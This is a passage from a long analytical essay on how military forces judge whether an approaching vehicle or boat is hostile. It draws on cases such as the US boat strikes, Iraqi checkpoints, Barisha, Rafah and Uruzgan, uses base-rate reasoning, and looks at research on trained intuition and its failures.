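Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says are carrying drugs. A running tally by WOLA (2025), a Washington-based human rights organisation, had reached 249 deaths in 70 strikes by 30 November 2026. A strike on 5 December killed two more people. U.S. Southern Command said the boat was a "go-fast" vessel on established trafficking routes and that "confirmed intelligence" showed it was involved in trafficking, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). The military did not publish that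 intelligence.

Like the cues from the van, the boat's route and type are weaker evidence when many fishermen and passengers use fast boats in the same waters. The intelligence may be much stronger, but outsiders can't assess it. In *Killing Spree*, a report for WOLA, Isacson and Walsh (2026) write that defence officials reportedly do not know the names of many of the people they kill, and class them all as at least "affiliates" of terrorist organisations. That word could cover a trafficker, a fisherman whom a trafficker has paid for one trip, or someone with a weaker connection.

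In May 2026 a group of Latin American news organisations working with the monitoring group Airwars published an investigation into the victims of US strikes on alleged drug boats (Airwars, *Major investigation names 20 victims of US strikes on alleged drug boats*, 2026). The victims it traced were overwhelmingly poor fishermen and boat transporters without criminal records, according to CounterVortex's *Identifying victims of the US boat strikes*. People without criminal records may still have been carrying drugs, and Isacson and Walsh say some of the dead had agreed to crew boats for modest pay. The 20 or so people identified may also differ from the other victims, whose families have often been too frightened to come forward.

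In the Kabul case, few people would dispute that Ahmadi was a lawful target if he really had been driving a bomb to the airport. But the crew of a boat full of cocaine may still be civilians whom it is illegal to attack.

The administration answers that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Justice Department argues in a classified opinion that the drugs are lawful military targets because they earn money for groups on the other side of that conflict. But drug money is at best an indirect contribution to the enemy's military action, so the drugs may not be a military objective. Even if the drugs are a lawful target, that alone does not make the crew combatants. Unless the crew are lawful targets for some other reason, their deaths count as incidental harm to civilians under the rule of proportionality.

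Critics such as Human Rights Watch (2026) also say that no armed conflict exists between the United States and any group in the Caribbean or the Pacific. If so, human rights law applies, and the state may kill a suspect only as a last resort against a threat to life. The government has refused to publish either the legal opinion or the list of organisations it is targeting.

For decades the US Coast Guard has instead stopped suspected smugglers by hailing them, firing warning shots and, if necessary, shooting out their engines. Two former officers quoted by Isacson and Walsh say it has stopped more than 1,000 vessels this way without deliberate loss of life. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied in 2025 that interdiction doesn't work, because the cartels treat the small share of cargo they lose as a cost of business. His argument is about deterrence and doesn't help anyone tell a smuggler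 from a fisherman. Boarding a boat does help, because the crew who search it find out whether the intelligence was right.

As of December 2026, the Pentagon still maintained that the operations complied with the law of armed conflict, while Democratic lawmakers and military law scholars still called them extrajudicial killings. Some Democrats have also alleged war crimes, citing in particular a follow-up attack on 2 September 2025 that killed two survivors clinging to wreckage. Roger Wicker, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he had seen no evidence of war crimes in the strikes that day. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived one strike have sued the administration, and so have relatives of two Trinidadians who died in another.

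## Hostile intent: judging a vehicle by its approach

The strike cell in Kabul watched its target for eight hours, but soldiers at a checkpoint or on the edge of a raid may first see a vehicle when it is a few hundred metres away. They have to judge it by its speed, its direction, and how the driver responds to their signals. If they conclude that an attack is imminent, American rules of engagement allow them to fire first.

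### What the rules count as a threat

Those rules derive from standing rules that the US military last updated in 2005, according to Just Security. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for its lawyers, defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people and property. It defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent force against any of them. The two terms also cover using or threatening force to impede the troops' mission, such as by threatening a team sent to recover a stranded pilot.

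Under the rules, "imminent" "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a van two minutes away can already be an imminent threat. Troops at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent from all the facts they know at the time. They should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but they don't have to.

Hostile intent depends only on a person's conduct, not on whether they belong to a declared hostile force. A farmer who mistakes soldiers for robbers and aims a rifle at them shows hostile intent even if he belongs to no armed group. Troops acting in self-defence should use no more force than they need to respond decisively to the threat, and once the threat is over they need a new reason to keep shooting.

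Gaston (2017) argues that a broad reading of these terms gives soldiers flexibility to deal with critical threats but also leads them to see threats where there are none. In Afghanistan, international forces killed civilians for coming too close to a convoy, running away when troops approached, and tending irrigation ditches. A frightened civilian has few safe options if both approaching and running away can count as threatening.

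### Warnings as a test

Before shooting to kill, soldiers are supposed to go through a series of steps called escalation of force. They signal to the driver with flags, shouts, lights or lasers, then fire a warning shot, then fire at the tyres or engine, and only then fire at the driver. They may skip steps when the threat is obvious.

Lieutenant Colonel Randall Bagwell, formerly the coalition's chief of operational law in Iraq, explained in The Army Lawyer (2008) how the purpose of these steps had changed. Peacekeepers used them on people they had already identified as a threat, such as a crowd throwing rocks, to avoid using more force than necessary. In Iraq the harder problem was identifying threats, and from 2005 the army used the steps for that. By May 2007 the card summarising the rules for troops in Iraq included an instruction to use escalation of force to determine whether hostile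 intent existed. The theory was that civilians would obey and insurgents would reveal themselves by driving on.

A warning used like this is a test, and soldiers learn less from it the more civilians fail it. Civilians may not see the signal, realise it is for them, understand what the soldiers want, or be able to stop in time. Suppose 80% of attackers drive on regardless of the warning. If only 4% of civilians drive on after a clear warning, driving on has a likelihood ratio of 20. If 40% do, the ratio is 2, as in the van example. If the warning comes too late for anyone to react, the ratio is about 1 and the soldiers learn nothing, though the driver will still seem to them to have ignored a warning.

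Bagwell largely accepts this. He treats disobedience as a significant sign of hostile intent if the driver understands the command, but says that a failure to get the driver's attention is inconclusive. In his account, many mistaken shootings happened because the soldiers' commands never got through. He is less careful about some other cues, such as sweating, shifty eyes and general nervousness, which he thinks can contribute to the decision even though most innocent people would be nervous with a machine gun pointing at them.

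He also found that the army's training was contradictory. Instructors told soldiers to begin the steps only after seeing hostile intent, and also to use the steps to find out whether there was any. Bagwell wanted a separate "threat assessment process", a phrase of his that the 2020 handbook uses. Soldiers could begin this process at the slightest suspicion, since waving a flag or shining a spotlight does no harm.

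### Checkpoints in Iraq

Human Rights Watch (2003) described a father who drove too close to an American checkpoint in the dark. He could see no soldiers, signs or lights and did not know he was supposed to stop. The soldiers opened fire and killed him and three of his children.

Daylight and hand signals did not always prevent civilian deaths. On the afternoon of 14 June 2005, a car approached a checkpoint in Ramadi at high speed while a US Marine waved at it to stop. At about 100 metres the Marine fired at the front grille, as the disabling step calls for. The shots stopped the car but killed seven people inside, including two children on the floor. *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2011) describes the case and counts 681 reported civilian deaths in escalation-of-force incidents.

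US troops killed about seven Iraqi civilians a week in such incidents in 2005, according to military figures that Macdonald (2006) reported for Reuters. A senior military intelligence source said there were about 4,000 incidents that year, and that fewer than 2% turned out to involve an actual threat. Nobody confirmed either number, and many of the incidents probably involved no shooting. But if the 2% figure is roughly right, at least 98% of the drivers who alarmed soldiers enough to make them react were harmless. Anyone judging a car at an Iraqi checkpoint should have started from roughly that base rate.

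The deaths fell to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who became the second-ranking US commander in Iraq that January, had ordered senior officers to investigate every serious casualty. The army was also retraining troops, handing out lasers to catch drivers' attention and trying to teach Iraqis how to behave near convoys. With so many changes at once, it is hard to know which worked. Bagwell attributes the fall to soldiers testing drivers first and discovering that most posed no threat. The shootings continued, though. Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous* puts the toll at about one civilian killed or injured at a checkpoint every day between 2006 and 2007. These figures cover only Iraqi casualties, so they can't show whether the soldiers took on more risk.

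Human rights organisations had asked for Arabic signs well ahead of the checkpoint, bright lights, and speed bumps or cones, according to Global Policy Forum. A senior American officer told Human Rights Watch in 2003 that the army had already learned the importance of signs and barriers. Yet the soldiers who killed the Italian intelligence officer Nicola Calipari at a checkpoint in 2005 had put out neither warning signs nor rubber speed bumps, according to the military's own report, cited by Human Rights Watch (2005).

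*U.S. seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (Stars and Stripes, 2006) reports that more than 70% of the incidents in an eight-week count in early 2006 happened in the daytime, so lights alone would not have been enough. Shouting often failed too, because "most kids can't speak Arabic," as Chiarelli said of his soldiers. Warning shots could ricochet and kill someone.

A speed bump avoids some of these problems because it slows a driver who can't read the sign or hasn't noticed the soldiers. It also gives everyone longer to react, as does placing the first barrier further out. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in six seconds, so moving the barrier from 100 to 300 metres out adds 12 seconds. And once nearly all civilians slow down, a car that speeds up stands out. These measures are much harder to use on a moving convoy or a night raid, where soldiers can't prepare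 the road in advance.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special operations troops raided a compound near Barisha in north-western Syria, where the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, was hiding. During the raid, US aircraft attacked a panel van on a nearby road. The attack killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand. Barakat says the three had been working at an olive press, were taking the shortest route to his village, and did not know about the raid.

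*Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes a redacted Pentagon assessment, dated June 2020, that NPR obtained by suing. At the start of the operation, troops fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors. Barakat says he and his friends saw no warning of this kind. At 11:26 p.m. the van approached a junction where US forces had fought someone moments before, and turned towards the compound. Ground troops were about 344 metres ahead of it. They watched it drive 165 metres along the road and did nothing to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit the van as it kept going.

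NPR calculated that a driver going only 15 miles an hour on an unlit road would have had two or three seconds to react. At 30 miles an hour, the driver would have had little more than one. There was also time for a better warning. At 15 miles an hour, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres before the shots. If the 344 metres were measured from the turn, the van was still about 180 metres from the troops when the shots landed, or nearly another half a minute away.

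US Central Command relied heavily on how the driver responded. Its spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, told NPR (2020) that a normal reaction to warning shots at night would be to stop and turn around, but that the van "accelerated" towards the helicopter. An attacker might well do that, but so might a driver who heard gunfire and wanted to get away, and two or three seconds is very little time to tell them apart.

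The troops had other reasons to be suspicious. Fighters might have been coming to help Baghdadi, and the van was driving towards the compound from a place where there had just been fighting. In terms of the invented van example, the raid had raised the base rate. But the military based its conclusion that the men were a threat on their failure to heed the warning, which was close to worthless as a test.

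The men then ran from the wrecked van, and the helicopter fired at them again. Urban said they had shown hostile intent by running towards the compound without raising their hands. A pilot had seen a secondary explosion and taken it as a sign of weapons and explosives on board, much as officials interpreted a fireball after the Kabul strike. The assessment could not establish what had exploded, and NPR found no indication that investigators had visited the site. The military found no evidence that the men were armed. In 2019 a defence official said that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on US helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that there had been no shooting from the van.

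Despite all this, the military classified the men as enemy combatants. Days after the raid, General McKenzie had described them as militants unaffiliated with the Islamic State and said that the van had "displayed hostile intent". By June 2020 the assessment used the term "unlawful enemy belligerents", which describes the men's status rather than their conduct and so needs separate evidence. An analyst recommended adding a short top-secret annex with that evidence, if it existed. Central Command told NPR in 2023 that it had no record of anyone writing one.

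The military doubted Barakat's account but apparently never contacted him. The Zomia Center, which campaigns for compensation for victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that he was taking olives to a press in the days before. Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, says the assessment focused on whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew and did not properly examine whether they had made a mistake. Troops can act reasonably and still kill civilians by mistake. The Pentagon later opened another review but never released the results.

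### What the software did

In her 2026 book *Project Maven*, Katrina Manson disclosed that software had played a part in the strike. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound that night, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Computer vision from Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed. Shabibi identifies this vehicle as the van. After the detection, the ground commander called in the attack.

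Software that detects vans in video should find a labourer's van as easily as a fighter's, so a detection has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gives no reason to suspect the vehicle is hostile. As far as the public accounts show, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then inferred hostility from its direction and its response to the warning shots. Shabibi's description of this as an "AI-powered attack" overstates the software's role.

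The detection still mattered because without it, the troops might have noticed the van later, or it might have driven past. Early notice can save civilians if someone uses the extra seconds to warn the driver properly, but it also draws attention to vehicles that nobody would otherwise have considered attacking. Crews also could not assume the detections were correct, since more than half were wrong in the programme's early days, according to Lawfare's review of Manson's book.

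### The ambulances near Rafah

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli troops killed 15 emergency workers in the Tel al-Sultan district of Rafah, in southern Gaza. Eight worked for the Palestine Red Crescent Society, six for Civil Defence and one for the United Nations, according to Newswav's *Video footage appears to contradict Israel's account of Gaza medic killings*.

The Israeli military first said that several vehicles had advanced "suspiciously" towards its troops without headlights or emergency signals. The Red Crescent then released a video from the phone of one of the dead paramedics. It shows clearly marked rescue vehicles with their headlights on and red emergency lights flashing, as Michigan Public's *Palestinian medics say a video of Gaza rescue crews under fire* (2025) reported. The military admitted that the video contradicted its account.

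The dispute over Barisha was mostly about what the van's behaviour meant. Near Rafah, the most specific cue in the army's first account did not exist. Without it, all that remained was the word "suspiciously", which is a conclusion about the vehicles rather than an observation anyone can check.

In a statement on 29 March, quoted by Euronews (2025), the military said its troops had fired on Hamas vehicles a few minutes before the other vehicles appeared. If the troops believed they had just killed Hamas fighters, they may have expected more to come and attack them. But ambulances are also among the vehicles most likely to drive towards a place where people have just been shot, so the arrival of more vehicles was weak evidence of an attack.

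An army inquiry reported on 20 April that a deputy battalion commander had mistaken the ambulances for Hamas vehicles "due to poor night visibility", and the military said it would dismiss him (Michigan Public, 2025). The inquiry also found breaches of orders and an "operational misunderstanding", according to DW's *Israel cites 'professional failures' in Gaza medics' deaths* (2025). Poor night visibility is a surprising reason for failing to see flashing lights, which are usually easier to see in the dark. But the video was filmed inside the convoy, so it doesn't show exactly what the troops could see.

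Israeli media briefed by the military reported that at least six of the dead belonged to militant groups. According to Inquirer, a military official would not give reporters any evidence for this, saying it was classified. Even if the troops identified six militants afterwards, that would not show they had any reason to fire when the vehicles approached.

A later reconstruction raises the possibility that this was more than a misjudgement. In February 2026, the research agency Forensic Architecture and the audio investigators Earshot concluded that all six vehicles had been marked and lit, according to Global Village Space's *Israeli troops fired 900 rounds at Gaza medics* (2026). They also reported that soldiers had shot some of the victims "execution-style" from close range. If so, a mistake about the approaching vehicles can't explain every death, because soldiers that close could have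 seen whom they were shooting.

### The case for firing early

Soldiers have a serious argument for not waiting until they are certain. Chiarelli, who wanted fewer shootings, told Stars and Stripes about a gunner near Fallujah who had fired on a vehicle heading for a control point. The vehicle turned out to be full of explosives, and Chiarelli said that many people would have died if the soldiers had not fired. The decision usually falls to a junior soldier, who may have only seconds and whose vision may be distorted by stress. A car bomb can kill from a distance, so a soldier who waits for certainty may get it too late. Insurgents who disguise themselves as civilians are also largely to blame for the confusion.

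Chiarelli replied that each mistaken shooting created more people willing to plant bombs. That gives soldiers as well as civilians a reason to want fewer mistakes, but it offers little help to a gunner when a car is coming straight at the checkpoint. It would help the gunner to know how long it is safe to wait before firing.

The hypothetical van is two minutes from the house, or about 1.3 kilometres away at 40 kilometres an hour. Suppose the commander needs 45 seconds for a missile to reach the van and, if it misses, for a second missile to follow, and wants to stop the van at least 100 metres short of the soldiers. The commander can then wait until the van is about a minute away to decide. Firing sooner guards against a missed shot or losing sight of the van, but otherwise gains little.

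The spare minute is enough for another warning, such as a flare and a burst of fire into the road well ahead of the van. Suppose 80% of hostile drivers but only 10% of civilians would drive on after it. Of 100 vans, each with a 38% chance of being hostile, about 30 hostile and 6 civilian vans would drive on. A commander who fired only at those would spare 56 civilian vans that an immediate strike would have hit. The other eight hostile vans would stop more than half a kilometre from the soldiers, with an armed drone still watching them.

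The new warning must differ enough from the first, because if the noise of the raid drowned out one warning shot, it may drown out the next. If 40% of the civilians drove on after the second warning too, the commander would hit 25 civilian vans instead of 6, along with the same 30 hostile ones.

There are also three people in the van. Chiarelli wanted soldiers to count heads, because few if any suicide car bombers in Iraq had carried passengers. Suppose that 18 of the 38 hostile vans are car bombs and 20 are bringing fighters. If 5% of the bombs, half of the vans with fighters and 40% of the civilian vans have three people in them, about 1 bomb, 10 vans with fighters and 25 civilian vans would match. The chance that this van is a bomb drops to about 3%. Fighters with rifles are still dangerous, but they have to get closer than a bomb does, so the commander can wait longer for them. But insurgents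 who learn that soldiers count heads can add passengers, and a soldier in Ramadi could not have counted children lying on the floor.

The soldiers' argument is much stronger if the van comes round a corner 100 metres from a checkpoint at 60 kilometres an hour. The gunner then has six seconds, which may not be enough for even one warning that a civilian could understand and obey. A barrier before the corner could give the gunner more time, but it has to be in place before the van arrives.

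## Trained intuition and the ways it fails

A gunner with six seconds to judge a car can't estimate base rates and multiply likelihood ratios. Even a commander with two minutes relies mostly on a trained sense of what a threat looks like. That sense is sometimes very good, and psychologists have a fairly clear idea of the conditions that make it so.

### Recognising a situation

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how the officers in charge at fires make decisions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that the officers usually thought of only one option, which was all they needed. The researchers had expected them to compare two. Klein's account of how the officers managed with one option is called the recognition-primed decision model.

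The officer first matches the fire to a pattern remembered from earlier fires. The match brings to mind what is probably happening and what to do about it. The officer then imagines carrying out that action in this building. If the imagined version goes wrong, the officer adjusts the plan, or drops it and tests the next idea the same way. The matching is automatic, while the mental test takes deliberate effort.

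A soldier at a checkpoint might decide in the same way. A car approaches without slowing, and the soldier recognises a driver who hasn't noticed the barrier, pictures shining a light at the windscreen, and reaches for the lamp. Another soldier, whose unit lost people to a car bomb last week, might match the same car to that attack and picture firing at the engine.

Both plans could pass the mental test, because it checks whether the action would work, and shooting out an engine does stop a car. The basic model has no separate check on whether the soldier has recognised the right pattern. A fire officer who misreads a fire will often see it behave unexpectedly and can change the plan, but a soldier can't undo a missile strike.

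In *Strategies of decision making*, Klein (1989) argued that military decision-makers relied too much on formal analysis, and recommended that they rely on recognizing familiar patterns in most combat situations. When there is no time for analysis, a soldier's decision depends heavily on how good those remembered patterns are.

### Two radar contacts

Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a famous success of trained intuition. In February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley was watching the radar aboard HMS Gloucester, a British destroyer, when a contact left the Kuwaiti coast and headed towards an American battleship. American bombers had been returning along that route, and the contact was about their size and speed. Riley felt almost at once that it was a missile, and the Gloucester shot it down. It was an Iraqi Silkworm, though nobody could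 be sure for several hours.

Riley could not explain how he had known. He thought the contact had accelerated as it left the coast, but the recordings showed no acceleration. Klein and his colleagues later suggested that the timing of its appearance may have alerted him. The missile was flying at about 1,000 feet, and the bombers usually at 2,000 to 3,000. Radar reflections from the land hide low-flying objects for longer, so the missile would have appeared on the screen slightly later, and further from the coast, than a bomber. Riley had spent weeks watching bombers come off that coast and may have noticed the difference without being able to name it.

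This explanation is plausible, but Klein's team worked it out afterwards for a single event. Collins, in *Gary Klein’s Sources of Power*, doubts that stories can reliably identify causes and effects. People retell this story partly because Riley was right. If he had felt equally sure and shot down a bomber, it would be an example of trained intuition failing.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew identified it as an F-14 fighter. It did not answer their radio warnings, and some of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's recordings showed that it was climbing. The captain fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

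The Navy's inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack led crew members to distort the data without realising it. Some later analysts proposed that the ship's computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a different aircraft, which really was descending. If so, the crew had misleading data as well as a strong expectation.

Riley could compare the contact with a detailed memory of normal traffic, while the Vincennes crew, in the middle of a gunfight, were comparing theirs with an attack they had been told to expect. According to Kahneman and Klein, skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same, so experts can't tell which kind they are relying on by how sure they feel.

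### Are the cues regular?

Klein, who had spent much of his career documenting successful intuition, compared notes with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his on its failures. They agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must contain cues that are regularly connected with the outcome, and people must have enough practice and feedback to learn them. A nurse who has treated many sick infants can meet both conditions, but someone who picks shares cannot, because public information rarely predicts how a particular share will do. The cues can be uncertain, as they are in poker, where skilled players still lose hands.

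Kahneman and Klein also warn that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on its quality, so weak, redundant evidence makes them overconfident. The van's driving after curfew and its unlit headlights fit together well, but the headlights may add little evidence beyond the curfew violation.

Vehicle targeting only partly meets the condition of regular cues. A car bomb weighs down a van, but so does a load of crops, and insurgents change their habits once they learn what soldiers look for. A soldier who guards one road for six months may learn its traffic well enough to notice when something is wrong, as Riley did. A drone crew in Nevada that watches one valley this week and another the next has much less chance to learn what is normal in either.

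Recognising a rifle and recognising an attack are also different skills. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau listed photo interpreters among the professions where experience produced real expertise, and intelligence analysts among those where it did not. A strike cell needs both kinds of work. Its analysts may deserve trust when they say that a figure on the video is a child, but anyone in the cell who says what the people in a convoy intend to do may deserve much less.

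### Who tells the crew that they were wrong?

Soldiers at a checkpoint often find out within minutes whom they have shot, which may be partly why checkpoint shootings in Iraq became less common. A drone crew may never find out. In 2021 the New York Times published an investigation by Azmat Khan based on about 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly in Iraq and Syria. Hardly any of the assessments recorded a visit to the site or an interview with survivors.

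Suppose that a crew takes part in 20 strikes and hits the wrong people in 8 of them. If the military discovers one in ten of its mistakes, the crew has a 43% chance of never hearing about any. It could then reasonably think its judgement excellent. When a crew holds fire, it is more likely to learn that it was wrong than that it was right, because an attacker it let pass may well go on to attack, while nothing happens to confirm that a farmer was harmless. Experience like this could teach crews that waiting is dangerous and that firing is usually correct.

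Feedback can be worse than none when it makes someone's judgment look better than it is. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early 20th century who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, but did not wash his hands in between, and so infected them himself. A military can similarly make its predictions look correct by labelling the people it kills as enemies. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes an American campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan whose airstrikes had killed 35 intended targets by February 2013. The military classed more than 200 other people who died as enemies killed in action. Some were probably fighters, but the military could apply the label without establishing that.

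Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military with access to classified records, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. This counts against the idea that a steady camera and plenty of time are enough to protect civilians. It doesn't prove that drone crews judge worse, since the two kinds of aircraft may have had different tasks. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski wrote that attacks harm civilians in two main ways. Attackers mistake civilians for fighters, or they fail to notice civilians near a real target.

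Counts of misidentification depend heavily on who investigates. The military attributed only about 4% of the cases in Khan's files to it. At the sites that Khan and her colleagues visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The sites were not a random sample of all strikes, but one would expect this gap if military investigators seldom visit the places that were hit.

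### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

The strike on three vehicles in Uruzgan shows these problems in unusual detail because much of what the crew said is public. The Los Angeles Times obtained the transcript through a freedom of information request, and Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published it in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Geographer Derek Gregory's essay *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations) combines the transcript with the interviews that Major General Timothy McHale's team conducted for the Army investigation.

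American special forces and Afghan troops were waiting to search the village of Khod at dawn. They had some reason to expect an attack. There had been intercepted radio messages about fighters gathering, and the Afghan troops said that only people bringing reinforcements drove down from that area at night with their lights on. The Israeli military later cited the opposite, a lack of headlights, as suspicious in an incident near Rafah.

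The Predator crew in Nevada soon found confirmation in almost everything. When the infrared camera showed a cold spot on each passenger's chest, the pilot said men there hid things in their clothes so drones could not identify them. When the screeners, the image analysts in Florida, reported a child, the sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. The screeners then reported a man helping a child into a vehicle. About a minute later, the pilot told the air controller in Khod that the crew had seen a possible use of human shields.

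At 6:17 the vehicles stopped and the passengers got out to pray. The sensor operator took this as typical of the Taliban, and the mission intelligence coordinator predicted that they would do "something nefarious". Devout Muslims ordinarily pray at dawn, so in rural Afghanistan this observation has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Soon afterwards the crew noticed a warm spot in the back of a truck, and the sensor operator said it was "all their guns".

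The crew can reasonably use what they already know to interpret a blurry image, but confirmation bias can lead them to mistake that interpretation for new evidence of what they already believed. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the men are fighters, and the warm spot is equally likely to appear on a fighter's truck and a farmer's. Seeing the spot should leave the probability at 50%. But if they decide that the spot must be guns because they suspect the men are fighters, and guns are ten times as common among fighters, they will raise the probability to 91% without having learned anything.

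The vehicles' change of course gave the crew a chance to reconsider. Just before 7:00, after two American jets had flown over, the vehicles stopped heading south towards Khod and turned west. The air controller wondered whether they were trying to avoid contact or to outflank the troops. A screener wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving, and then that they were too far away to be outflanking anyone. The crew never passed her view to the controller. When investigators later asked what the convoy could have done to prevent the attack, the controller said it could have gone north.

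If driving towards the village makes an attack more likely, turning away has to make it less likely. Suppose that 70% of attackers would keep heading for Khod and 30% would circle round, while civilians are equally likely to do either. Starting from 50%, the probability of an attack rises to 58% if the vehicles keep going and falls to about 38% if they turn. The crew sensibly allowed for a flanking movement, but they gave the turn almost no weight as evidence against an attack.

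Some people further up the chain of command read the same video differently. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, saw no hostile act or hostile intent. He noted that the vehicles were moving away and that nearly everyone in the country had a rifle. The headquarters decided to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. A more senior colonel at Bagram wanted a strike because he believed the convoy was closing on Khod, although he had not looked at a map. The ground commander in Khod, who did not know about the plan to stop the vehicles, concluded that they were completing an encirclement and had other helicopters attack them. The convoy was about 5.5 kilometres from the village when it first appeared on the drone's video. When it was struck, it was about 15 kilometres away, according to one member of McHale's team, or 21 by another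 account.

The pilot told the investigators that assuming a flanking movement was the conservative call because it was safest for the troops. This is a serious argument for preparing for an attack, but it doesn't justify withholding the screener's view. The ground commander could have prepared for the worst and still known that a trained analyst thought the vehicles were leaving.

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) says that the drone crew ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also blames command posts for not giving the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

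### What experiments add

Investigations of disasters can't show how often the same habits of mind lead to good decisions, but experiments can at least isolate the effect of an expectation. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), Paul Taylor put 306 police officers through a simulated call about a suspicious man, which ended with the man quickly pulling a phone from his pocket. Taylor randomly varied what the dispatcher told the officers beforehand. Just under three in ten shot the man when the dispatcher had not mentioned an object. About six in ten did when told that he seemed to be holding a gun, and about one in twenty when told that he was on the phone.

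The officers who expected a gun had reason to, since a dispatcher's report is evidence. Their mistake came from the dispatcher's false report, much as a ground commander's might come from a drone crew's. The experiment also shows how much an accurate report can help. The Uruzgan commander may have lost that help when the crew played down the reports of children.

Some mistaken shots result more from poor self-control than from mistaken belief. Adam Biggs, Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff, in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (2015), found that volunteers who were worse at stopping an action they had begun also shot more simulated civilians. Computer exercises in stopping such actions reduced the number they shot. Such training could help a gunner at a checkpoint, but it would probably have done little in Uruzgan, where the crew had more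 than three hours to think and nobody fired by reflex.

Live video tends to crowd out other information. Krebs (2023), in *Above the law*, describes a simulated emergency in which John McGuirl, Nadine Sarter and David Woods gave the people in charge live aerial images alongside written and spoken reports. Nearly all of those in charge missed important changes that the reports mentioned but the images did not show. Krebs also cites a field study in which soldiers on patrol who received video from a robot vehicle ahead of them were slower to get their bearings and respond to threats than soldiers without it.

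Krebs, a legal scholar, argues that this affects legal judgements as well as military ones, since lawyers and commanders often decide whether an attack is lawful by watching the same video. Her evidence comes from the records of two American and two Israeli attacks rather than from an experiment. She chose these attacks because misread images had contributed to civilian deaths, so, as she acknowledges, they can't show how common the problem is.

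In July 2014, Israeli forces killed four boys aged 10 and 11 on a beach in Gaza. The forces had intelligence that Hamas fighters would gather at a compound in the harbour, and a drone team saw figures running into it. A naval intelligence officer later said that children and men run differently, and described a feeling that the missiles had hit adults. But a military expert who reviewed the video for the state said it was very difficult to tell that the figures were not adults. The officer had a strong intuition about something the camera could barely show, so the regular cues that reliable intuition depends on were missing.

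The Attorney General's office declined to reopen the case. It accepted that anyone on the ground could easily have seen that the targets were children, but said the attack had to be judged legally from the position of the person who approved it, who had relied on aerial video. Krebs asks why the military's main precaution was a tool that could not distinguish a child from an adult. Unless that choice is examined too, a worse camera would make a mistake easier to excuse. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, she suggests that knowing about these biases may increase what attackers are legally required to do to verify a target.

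### Proposed remedies

The most popular proposal is to appoint a dissenter, as the Air Force's inspector general recommended after the Kabul strike. Evidence that this works is mixed. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), compared groups containing someone who really disagreed with groups in which someone had been told to play the part, and found that real disagreement did more to make people think in new ways. An appointed critic may still be useful if nobody else will speak up, but colleagues can easily discount objections they know are part of the job.

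In the Uruzgan strike, people in Florida and Kandahar had already raised real objections, but these did not reach the man who ordered it. The same thing happened in 2011, when a Predator killed two American servicemen in Afghanistan. According to the Press Herald, the pilot did not know that an analyst in Indiana had doubts about whom the drone was about to hit. Guaranteeing that such doubts reach the commander in the analyst's own words would probably help more than appointing another critic. Krebs similarly proposes that the military highlight disagreements over what the images show. Considering these disagreements would take a commander a few seconds, which are scarce in a case like the van.

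More careful language might help too. McHale recommended banning the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility, and McChrystal agreed. Army guidance later warned that words like "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about intent. In the van case, the sensor operator could report that the vehicle "has not stopped" rather than that it "ignored the warning", which assumes that the driver noticed it.

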